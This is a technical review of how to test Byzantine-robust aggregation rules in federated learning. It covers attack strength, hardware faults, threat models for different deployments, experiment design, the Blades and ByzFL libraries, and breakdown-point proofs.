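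Strong attacks also test defences poorly when the task is easy. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses five attacks stronger than label flipping, with up to 40% of participants malicious. On its synthetic dataset, the median and Krum stayed at about 87% to 90%, close to the 92% without an attack. Comparisons between attacks need equal numbers of attackers. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), 60% of participants are malicious in the sign-flipping test and 70% in the inner-product manipulation test, so a difference between the results may come from the extra attackers.

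Some papers now run several attacks at once. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that defences designed for one type of attack become weaker when malicious participants mix several types. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tests six attacks separately, reports each rule's worst result, and then combines the attacks. In the separate tests, two of the competing rules were among the best under the A Little Is Enough and mimic attacks but the worst under inner-product manipulation.

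The combined test is not necessarily harder than the separate ones. With six Byzantine participants and six attacks, only one participant carries out each attack, so attacks on Krum lose the advantage of having several participants send identical updates.

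## When is a simple attack the right test?

Calibrated attacks are often harder to withstand than simple ones, but they assume more about the attacker. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that sign-flipping requires no access to honest gradients, whereas inner-product manipulation uses their average. Simple attacks also need little computation. Random replacement takes one draw of random numbers per message, while a Min-Max attacker must compare messages and search for a scale in every round.

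A simple attack is also enough to show that a rule is not robust. If the rule works without an attack but collapses when a permitted number of participants send noise, there is no need to try a cleverer attack.

Researchers also defend simple attacks as models of accidental faults. Evidence from hardware supports this only in part.

### Corruption spread over every message

Most tests corrupt some messages completely and leave the rest intact. Xie and colleagues also tested faults that corrupt a few numbers in nearly every message. In their bit-flip experiment on MNIST, they targeted the first 1,000 of the network's roughly 118,000 parameters. For each one, they flipped four bits in one of the 20 values the server received. This changed fewer than one in 2,000 of the numbers sent, but about 50 per message.

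Computers store such numbers as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, a study of hardware faults in language-model training, give the effect of flipping bit $j$ of the exponent of a number $g$:

$$\frac{|g_{\text{flipped}}|}{|g|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was } 0,\\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was } 1. \end{cases}$$

Xie and colleagues flipped the sign, one bit of the fraction, and the two highest exponent bits, $j = 7$ and $j = 6$. In a gradient value between about $10^{-19}$ and 2, bit 7 is 0 and bit 6 is 1, so flipping both multiplies the value by $2^{128} \times 2^{-64} = 2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Flipping the fraction bit changes the size by at most 25%. The fault therefore acts like an inverse attack with a very large multiplier, applied to single numbers instead of whole messages.

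Only the coordinate-wise median and the mean around median withstood the attack. Both treat each parameter separately, and for every parameter at least 19 of the 20 values were intact. Krum and Multi-Krum failed for every value of $f$ tested. Krum has to output a whole message, and every message contained enormous errors.

The geometric median failed too, probably because the errors were in different parameters in each message. The 20 messages would then lie far from the origin in nearly perpendicular directions, with no cluster of intact messages. The geometric median is the point with the least total distance to the messages, and here it would be close to their plain average, which includes all the errors.

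The gambler attack, which multiplies randomly chosen numbers on one of 20 servers by $-10^{20}$, had the same outcome on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In roughly a third of rounds every message is corrupted, so Krum has to output a corrupted one, and one such step can ruin the model. The attack can defeat the median only if it corrupts at least ten values of the same parameter in one round, which has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-28}$ per parameter.

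These faults reverse the ranking from the omniscient attack, which Krum withstood and the median did not. Xie and colleagues recommended the coordinate-wise median for most applications because they considered the omniscient attack unrealistic. This was too optimistic, since much simpler biased noise reduced the median's accuracy to the level of guessing in later experiments by Li, Ngai and Voigt.

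### Silent errors in large training runs

Hardware sometimes computes a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports of how often this happens. Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures may be too low, because some errors leave no visible trace.

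Ma and colleagues trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such errors, and compared the results with those from healthy machines. The errors came in bursts. On one machine, an average of about four in 100 million values in one part of the computation were wrong, but at the worst moment the wrong values were off by a factor of almost 10 trillion.

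The complete gradients nevertheless stayed close to the correct ones, and the largest error was 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. Huge factors can have this little effect when the correct values are close to zero. If the honest gradient had a length of 1, the random vectors in the running example would be more than a million times as long as a 5.1% error.

Even so, the faults could do serious harm. On one machine, the training error spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model answered every question in a test set wrongly. Models on other machines had spikes earlier in training and recovered.

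Deliberately injected faults can be much larger. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. The gradient's length was normally about 2, but faults in the stage that computes gradients raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and sometimes to infinity. In their smallest model, which has 60 million parameters, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 200 would have a length of about 1.5 million, so it can match a severe fault in length.

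Gaussian noise also matches these faults poorly because it changes every parameter by a similar amount, whereas the faulty machines got a few values badly wrong. It never produces infinities or "not a number" values, which were common when Altenbernd and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit. One such value makes the mean undefined and, depending on the code, can disrupt the sorting or distance calculations in a robust rule.

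The inverse attack has even less support as a model of hardware faults, because flipping the sign bit had no noticeable effect in the same study. A programming mistake could still reverse a whole gradient.

Timing matters as well. Tests usually corrupt messages in every round, but real faults are rare. Altenbernd and colleagues varied the frequency of one fault and measured the model's loss, a measure of error, after 1,000 training steps:

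| Frequency of the fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| No fault | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A test with a fault in every round can therefore greatly overstate the damage from occasional faults. But the size of the immediate disturbance does not reliably predict lasting harm. Xia and colleagues found that faults in the queries and keys, which determine what a language model attends to, barely raised the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Faults in several other parts caused larger jumps in loss that faded.

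An operator that owns all the machines can also repeat a suspicious computation instead of using robust aggregation. Altenbernd and colleagues did this whenever the size of the weight updates jumped. In their smallest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the affected steps brought it back to 3.50. Checking for jumps slowed training by about 1%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a production system that detects and isolates faulty machines.

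### The case that strong attacks exaggerate the danger

Deliberate attackers need access to participants, which may be hard to get. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argues that research on attacks and defences assumes far too many compromised participants, commonly 20% to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so compromising 25% of them would mean compromising 250 million phones.

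They put the cost of a phone at about $25, not counting the work of breaking into it, avoiding detection and keeping the malicious code up to date. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker with that much access could make more money from fraud. Someone inside the company who could reach so many phones would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

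Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for attackers to control at most 0.01% of participants if they alter messages, and at most 0.1% if they only corrupt training data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of real attacks. The researchers also reject the assumption that attackers can see honest participants' data.

When 0.01% of participants were malicious, plain averaging lost 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on a dataset of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. The robust rules and norm-bounding lost at most about one point. Norm-bounding clips long updates before averaging, and takes about as much computation as plain averaging.

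Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" depends on how they measured accuracy. They compared the *best* accuracy reached in any round, with and without the attack. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants were malicious, it would pick one about once every 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues state that a single malicious participant stops all further learning under averaging, so the reported accuracy may belong to a model from before the first attack. An operator could use that model only if it tested the model from every round and kept the best, rather than deploying the final one. The results for norm-bounding and the robust rules are more convincing, because one enormous message cannot destroy the model under those rules.

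### The StackOverflow experiment

Khan and colleagues tested averaging on a larger scale in their 2025 review. They trained a language model on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, treating each of its 342,477 users as a participant. The server picked 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds. When 20% of participants used the optimised attack of 2019, they did significant damage. With fewer than about 2% malicious, plain averaging was unaffected. (Another passage in the paper puts the limit at 5%.)

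The rarity of malicious participants cannot alone explain this result. At 2%, the server would pick at least one of them in 64% of rounds, so if a single huge message could ruin the mean, training should have failed almost immediately. Two explanations seem possible, and the experiment does not separate them. The optimised attack may have kept its messages fairly small, as it would to get past a robust rule. The server also used Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so a huge message would not produce an equally huge step.

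However, Adam would not necessarily make huge messages harmless. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments without clipping, a single corrupted gradient made Adam's running average of squared gradients infinite, and training stopped. Plain averaging on Stack Overflow should therefore also be tested against very large random vectors, which could be a harder test than the optimised attack. Even if only 0.01% of participants were malicious, they would have seven or eight chances to send one.

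### Where high shares are plausible

The argument from cost applies much less to small groups of organisations than to phones. Federated learning between organisations typically involves 2 to 100 members, all of which take part in every round. One bad member out of five is 20%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues call unrealistic for phones. Khan and colleagues stress that such small systems are widely used and that experiments on them still matter.

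Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that altering messages is impractical here too. Banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution, so an attacker would have to break into one and stay unnoticed. They therefore tested only corrupted data supplied by the organisations' users, and it had no effect even on plain averaging. Their argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks, though it rests on judgement rather than evidence. It does not cover mistakes, since a hospital that installs a faulty software version can send wrong updates for weeks without anyone breaking in or breaching a contract.

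Open networks, which anyone can join, are harder to defend. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can block fake accounts. If nobody can block them, one attacker can easily create many participants, and the share of malicious ones has no obvious limit. If the network is also decentralised, it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the honest participants' messages.

Attackers with limited knowledge can calibrate their attacks in other settings too. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, the attackers use only the data on compromised devices. They train the shared model to make more errors on that data, rescale the resulting update to the average length of their own honest updates, and then search for the multiple of it that moves the server's output farthest. Like A Little Is Enough, which also does not need to see honest messages, this attack works best when the attackers'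 data resembles everyone else's.

### Which threat model suits which deployment

The choice depends on who can send a bad message, how many participants they control and what they can see:

| Deployment | Plausible threat | Share of bad participants | Role of simple attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's data centre | hardware faults and bugs | usually very small, in bursts | suitable if they imitate real faults, including infinite values |
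| App on millions of phones | a few compromised devices, or corrupted training data | perhaps 0.1% or less | a rare but enormous message is a suitable test |
| Small group of organisations | faulty software at one member, possibly a dishonest member | 20% if one of five | suitable for faults, too weak for a dishonest member |
| Open network | attackers with many identities, who may see their neighbours' models | no clear limit | useful only as a first check |

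When the participants are phones, the number of malicious phones in a single round matters as well as their overall share. If each round has 50 participants and 0.1% of phones are malicious, only about one round in 800 includes two or more malicious phones. Attacks that rely on several identical messages, such as those on Krum, would rarely have enough malicious phones in a round to work.

These limits do not justify weak tests in a paper that claims Byzantine resilience without naming a deployment, because a successful attack counts against that claim however many resources it would require.

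## How can a test be built so that passing it means something?

When a rule keeps its accuracy under attack, either the rule worked or the attack was too weak to matter. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs comparison runs, attacks of many sizes, and at least one attack designed against the rule. The plan below uses the running example of 20 participants, six of them Byzantine.

### Start without an attacker

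The experimenter first trains with 20 honest participants, once with the mean and once with the rule under test. The difference in accuracy shows how much the rule reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. Another run averages only the 14 participants that will stay honest in the attack runs. A server that could identify the attackers would do the same, so this run's accuracy is a realistic upper limit for the attack runs.

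These controls matter because some robust rules fail with no attacker present. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained with 20 participants, all honest, on a version of MNIST in which each class had only a fraction as many images as the one before.

| Rule | Similar data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
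| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

An experimenter who ran only the attack could easily blame it for the median's 17-point loss.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) found the same failure even after shuffling the images among participants. Each of 16 participants computed its gradient from a single image. Every class had half as many images as the one before, so the two largest classes made up about 75% of the data. Models trained with the median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at 75% accuracy because they learned only those two of the ten classes. Gradients from one class resemble each other, so a gradient from a rare class looks like an outlier.

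Adding participants does not help, as a smaller example shows. Suppose an odd number of honest participants each send $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always output $+1$ or $-1$, however many participants there are. Larger batches solve the problem on MNIST when participants have similar data, because each gradient then averages over several classes, but not when each participant has different classes.

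The trimmed mean did not stop at 75%, but such a result depends on how much the server trims. With $f = 0$ it trims nothing and is the same as the mean. A control run should therefore use the same $f$ as the attack runs, even though it has no attackers.

Without the control, a rule can also look robust because it had little accuracy to lose. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* reports accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital on Fed-ISIC2019, a dataset of skin images. With one attacker, Krum's accuracy fell from 18.2% without an attack to 17.9% averaged over the attacks, while plain averaging fell from 45.5% to 38.5%. Krum lost less accuracy, but plain averaging was still more than twice as accurate under attack. The paper computes accuracy with and without attacks over the same honest hospitals, so a change in which hospitals count as honest cannot distort the comparison.

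*Byzantine-Robust Muon* uses another kind of control, an attack of strength zero. Its 20 honest participants keep the same data, and the five Byzantine ones send copies of the honest mean. This control is suitable for the geometric median, which the paper tests, but it would make Krum look better than it is, because Krum tends to select identical copies and would output the exact honest mean.

### Sweep the scale, then attack the rule itself

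Next come the three simple attacks. Their sizes should be relative to the honest messages, because a standard deviation of 200 means something different in every network. For the running example, a reasonable range is:

| Attack | Sizes to test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 0, 1, 10 and 10,000 times the length of an honest message | vectors near zero can stall Krum; very long ones expose a server that trims too little |
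| Inverse | $c$ = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 10 and 100, with separate and with shared gradients | Krum is weak against small values; the mean reverses above 2.33; shared gradients push the median hardest |
| Additive noise | $\sigma$ = 0.3, 1, 10 and 100 times the honest spread, with mean 0 and with mean $\sigma/3$ | only the biased version drifts steadily in one direction |

That makes 24 settings. The calibrated attacks need a sweep too. For A Little Is Enough, the experimenter varies the shift from about 0.1 to 2 standard deviations in both directions. For inner-product manipulation, the sweep covers multiples of the honest mean from $-0.1$ to $-10$. If participants have different data, the test also needs the mimic attack. Karimireddy and colleagues tried this attack with five Byzantine participants out of 25. When participants had different data, it cut accuracy to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with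 the median, while accuracy with the mean was 92.7%. With similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule.

The last attack should exploit whatever the defence relies on. SignGuard, for example, filters messages partly by the share of their entries that are positive, and it stopped the standard versions of A Little Is Enough and Min-Max. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, used their knowledge of this filter to make a small change to the attack. They inverted half of the signs but kept the share of positive entries normal, which made SignGuard vulnerable.

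*Byzantine-Robust Muon* goes further and lets the attacker query the rule. The defence groups messages at random before combining them. In the ordinary attacks, the attacker chooses its messages without knowing the grouping, while the querying attacker uses four trial messages to observe the next grouping and can then adjust what it sends. Few real attackers could do this, but the result bounds how much keeping the grouping secret helps the defence.

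### Check that the attack reaches the model

A sweep can still fail to test robustness. In the appendix to *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2025), Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx warn that a rule based on trimming removes the messages of a badly designed attack. The honest participants then train as usual, and their good accuracy looks like evidence of robustness. For instance, when Multi-Krum discards six long random vectors, the experiment only measures how well 12 honest participants can train a model.

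To notice this, the experimenter should record more than accuracy. For Krum and Multi-Krum, they should record how often the server selects a Byzantine message. For the medians and the trimmed mean, they should record how far the output moves from what the honest messages alone would have given. If the server never selects a Byzantine message, or the output doesn't move, the run shows that the rule can reject that attack, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a Byzantine message gets through.

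The problem is worse in a decentralised network, where participants see only their neighbours. An attack built around the average of all honest models may be far from the models in one neighbourhood, so the participants there reject it. Gaucher and colleagues therefore build the attack around the receiving participant's own model. Each Byzantine participant sends a different message to each neighbour and searches for the scale that moves that neighbour's result farthest from the honest one.

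They also designed an attack for sparse networks, Spectral Heterogeneity, which finds the two parts of the network most weakly connected to each other and pushes their models in opposite directions. On MNIST, it did more damage than A Little Is Enough to three of the four methods they tested. Their own clipping rule largely withstood it. But each learning experiment used only one random seed, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

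### Report the worst result

An attacker chooses the attack that works best, so the relevant figure for a rule is its lowest accuracy over all the attacks. An average can rank rules the other way round. **The accuracies in this table are invented:**

| Attack (invented data) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 88% | 76% |
| Inverse | 87% | 75% |
| Additive noise | 86% | 74% |
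| A Little Is Enough | 85% | 71% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 34% | 69% |
| Average | 76% | 73% |
| Worst | 34% | 69% |

Rule A wins on average, but an attacker who knows about inner-product manipulation can reduce its score to 34%. The average also depends on how many easy attacks the experimenter includes. Two more attacks on which the rules score 88% and 76% would raise Rule A's average to 79.4% without making it any safer. Adding attacks can only lower a rule's worst result or leave it unchanged.

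Taking a minimum selects for bad luck as well as bad performance. If none of the 24 settings had any effect, the worst of 24 single runs would still lie about two standard deviations below the average. The experimenter should therefore average over seeds for each attack before taking the minimum. It takes less computation to run everything once and then repeat only the few most damaging settings with new seeds.

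### Vary the attackers, the data and the seeds

A test at a single value of $f$ can miss a sudden drop in accuracy. In *Blades*, Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 under the A Little Is Enough attack. Median aggregation reached 69.4% accuracy with 10% malicious participants, 46.0% with 15%, and 27.9% with 20%. The standard deviation between runs rose from 0.6 to 3.1 to 10.7 points. The choice of seed matters most near the point where a rule starts to fail, which is also where comparing rules is most interesting.

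A test is easier to interpret if it keeps the honest participants fixed and adds attackers to them. If attackers instead replace honest participants, each increase in $f$ also removes honest data, and the effect of the attack is hard to separate from the effect of losing that data.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) shows that three runs can be too few for a reliable comparison. Under bit flipping on MNIST, its basic comparison method reached 76.5% with a standard deviation of 11.7 over three seeds, and the proposed method reached 86.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure extends about 29 points either way. A stronger alternative reached 81.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and comparing the proposed method with this alternative gives much better evidence that the proposed method helps.

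A comparison can also be unfair if the experimenter tunes the learning rate more thoroughly for a new method than for its competitors. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* chooses the learning rate in separate runs with a different seed, based mainly on accuracy without an attack, and reports accuracy on held-out test data.

The 24 simple settings alone require 1,080 runs per rule with three values of $f$, three levels of heterogeneity and five seeds, so software that automates such experiments is useful.

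### Blades and ByzFL

Blades, the software accompanying the paper of the same name, can run federated learning with one gradient per round or with several local steps. Li and colleagues used it for about 1,500 runs covering six attacks, six rules and three datasets. The attacks were label flipping, sign flipping, random replacement (which they call "noise"), A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation and Min-Max. The rules included the two medians, the trimmed mean and DnC. The runs on the two image datasets had 60 participants, up to 40% of them malicious.

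To tune an attack in Blades, the user lists several values for each setting, and the software trains a model for every combination. One sample file combines zero or five attackers, two rules, and either label flipping or inner-product manipulation at a strength of 0.1 or 100, for 12 runs. This is slow, but it measures the accuracy of the trained model, which is what matters.

In the 2023 study by Li, Ngai and Voigt, the results depended heavily on the training algorithm. On Fashion-MNIST with one gradient per round, sign flipping barely affected any aggregation rule, even with 30% malicious participants. With 20 local steps, it defeated four of the six rules at 15%, and DnC could not withstand even 5%. The attacks A Little Is Enough and Min-Max showed the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overrated some defences, since the original tests of DnC and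 SignGuard used only single gradients.

Random replacement defeated four aggregation rules on Fashion-MNIST with only 10% malicious participants, partly because the *honest* participants' gradients grew out of control. Clipping the gradients and normalising the values inside the network made training much more stable. An experimenter who looked only at the final accuracy would have blamed the aggregation rule for the whole failure, when part of it came from the way the network trained.

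*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a newer library with about ten aggregation rules and four methods that process messages before aggregation, such as bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing. Its standard attacks are sign flipping, label flipping, inner-product manipulation and A Little Is Enough.

ByzFL also has optimised versions of the last two, in which the attacker tries a range of scales on the current honest messages and uses the one that moves the aggregate farthest from their mean. The scale can therefore change during training, and the search needs no extra training runs. But the attacker optimises only one round at a time, and the largest error is not always the most harmful. A thorough test would use both methods of tuning.

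The library summarises results in a grid, with the number of attackers on one axis and the heterogeneity of the data on the other. Each cell shows the worst result over the chosen attacks. In an example with ten honest and two Byzantine participants and very heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean did well under the optimised version of A Little Is Enough but poorly under two other attacks, even with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing. An average over the attacks would have partly hidden the two poor results.

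For each attack, though, ByzFL takes the *highest* test accuracy reached during training, and then the minimum over the attacks. Using the highest value makes the grid too generous because it hides any later collapse in accuracy, as in *Back to the Drawing Board*. It is safer to use final accuracy, or the accuracy of a model that the experimenter selects using separate validation data.

### What proofs add

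A proof covers untried attacks and can also establish a rule's breakdown point, the share of Byzantine participants above which the rule's error has no bound. Bareilles and colleagues state that, with a central server, no rule can be robust in their sense unless $n > 2f$.

That limit provides a way to test the attack. Suppose ten of the 20 participants are Byzantine, so no guarantee is possible, and they send long random vectors. Each honest message still has nine honest neighbours, and Krum, set to $f = 10$, counts only the nearest eight, so it outputs an honest message and passes. If a rule survives an attack even under these conditions, the attack is clearly far from the worst case.

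Extra processing can lower the breakdown point. Bucketing averages small random groups of messages before applying a rule, which makes the honest messages more alike. With groups of two, an average of 5.2 of the ten groups in the running example contain a Byzantine message. At least half the groups are therefore usually contaminated, although only 30% of the participants are Byzantine.

In decentralised learning, the limit depends on the network. Gaucher and colleagues measure how well the honest participants are connected by a number $\mu_2$, the algebraic connectivity, and let $b$ be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any of them has. A guarantee based on these two numbers alone requires

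$$2b < \mu_2 .$$

If everyone is connected to everyone else, $\mu_2$ is the number of honest participants, so a guarantee is possible only if fewer than a third of all participants are Byzantine. One of the paper's test networks has 26 honest participants in two groups, with $\mu_2 = 16$. On this network, a guarantee is impossible with eight or more Byzantine neighbours, and the paper's own rule has one for up to three. Experiments are most useful with four to seven, where neither proof applies.

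A high breakdown point does not make the output accurate. The median can withstand almost half of the participants being Byzantine, and still lost 17 points with none. This is why Bareilles and colleagues measure the error itself, using the smallest $\kappa$ for which a rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust. For Multi-Krum, they prove that this value is at most

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\},$$

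where $m$ is the number of messages it averages. In the running example, the limit stays at Krum's 10.2 until $m$ reaches 12, where it falls to 9.4, though the true $\kappa$ may behave differently.

The same paper finds lower limits by constructing bad cases, which can be used directly as attacks. In one example, the model has a single parameter and Multi-Krum averages the $m = 14$ messages with the best scores. Of the 14 honest participants, six send $-1$ and eight send 0, while six Byzantine participants send slightly less than $+1$. The messages at 0 have the best scores, followed by the Byzantine ones because they lie slightly closer to 0 than the messages at $-1$ do. Multi-Krum therefore outputs about $+0.43$, while the honest mean is $-0.43$, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though no Byzantine message is unusually large.

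Proofs can also show that passing every test would not be enough. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues consider all methods that ignore which participant sent which message in earlier rounds, including Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean. For any such method, there are strongly convex problems on which an attacker can keep the error at or above the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

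however long training lasts. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ measures how sharply the error function curves. Their remedy is momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients. This cancels much of the honest noise and so exposes a constant push. In the CIFAR-10 test from *Blades*, momentum on the participants' side raised the median from 27.9% to 52.2% with 20% malicious participants. Momentum on the server lowered it to 14.3%.

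All these guarantees rest on assumptions. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same participants stay Byzantine throughout, because their lower bound would apply to every method if the set of attackers could change each round. With heterogeneous data, the spread of the honest messages does not shrink to zero, so neither does the error that an $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee permits. The proofs also require $f$ to be at least the true number of attackers. They apply to a formula, so they do not rule out mistakes in the code that a test runs.

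### What a paper has to report

Khan and colleagues set a useful example in their 2025 review by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities separately, and then the training settings for each dataset. A reader who wants to repeat an attack needs at least the following:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | whether the attacker sees honest messages, the rule and the rule's settings |
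| Target | gradient, update or full parameters; each local step or only the finished message |
| Formula | multiplier, mean and standard deviation (not just "noise of 0.1"); one shared message or separate ones |
| Tuning | the range of scales, what the search maximises, and how often it runs |
| Participants | $n$, the true number of attackers, the $f$ given to the rule, and how the experimenter chose the attackers |
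| Network | for decentralised learning, who is connected to whom and the number of Byzantine neighbours |
| Data | how the experimenter divided it, with the numerical setting for heterogeneity |
| Training | model, rounds, batch size, local steps, learning rates, momentum and where it is applied |
| Server processing | clipping, rescaling or bucketing, and whether the attack comes before or after it |
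| Results | every attack separately, the controls, the number of seeds, the spread, and which round the accuracy comes from |

An attack's name is not enough without these details, because implementations differ. In *Blades*, a sign-flipping participant reverses its own gradient at every local step. ByzFL's sample code computes a single sign-flipped vector from all the honest messages, and every Byzantine participant sends it. A published formula may also differ from the software. For the A Little Is Enough attack, the text of *Blades* subtracts the shift, while its sample code adds one standard deviation.

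Published code resolves most such doubts if the paper also gives the version. ByzFL stores an entire experiment in one settings file, which makes it easy to share. But the sample file leaves the parameters of A Little Is Enough empty, so the strength of the attack depends on the library's default, which a later release could change.
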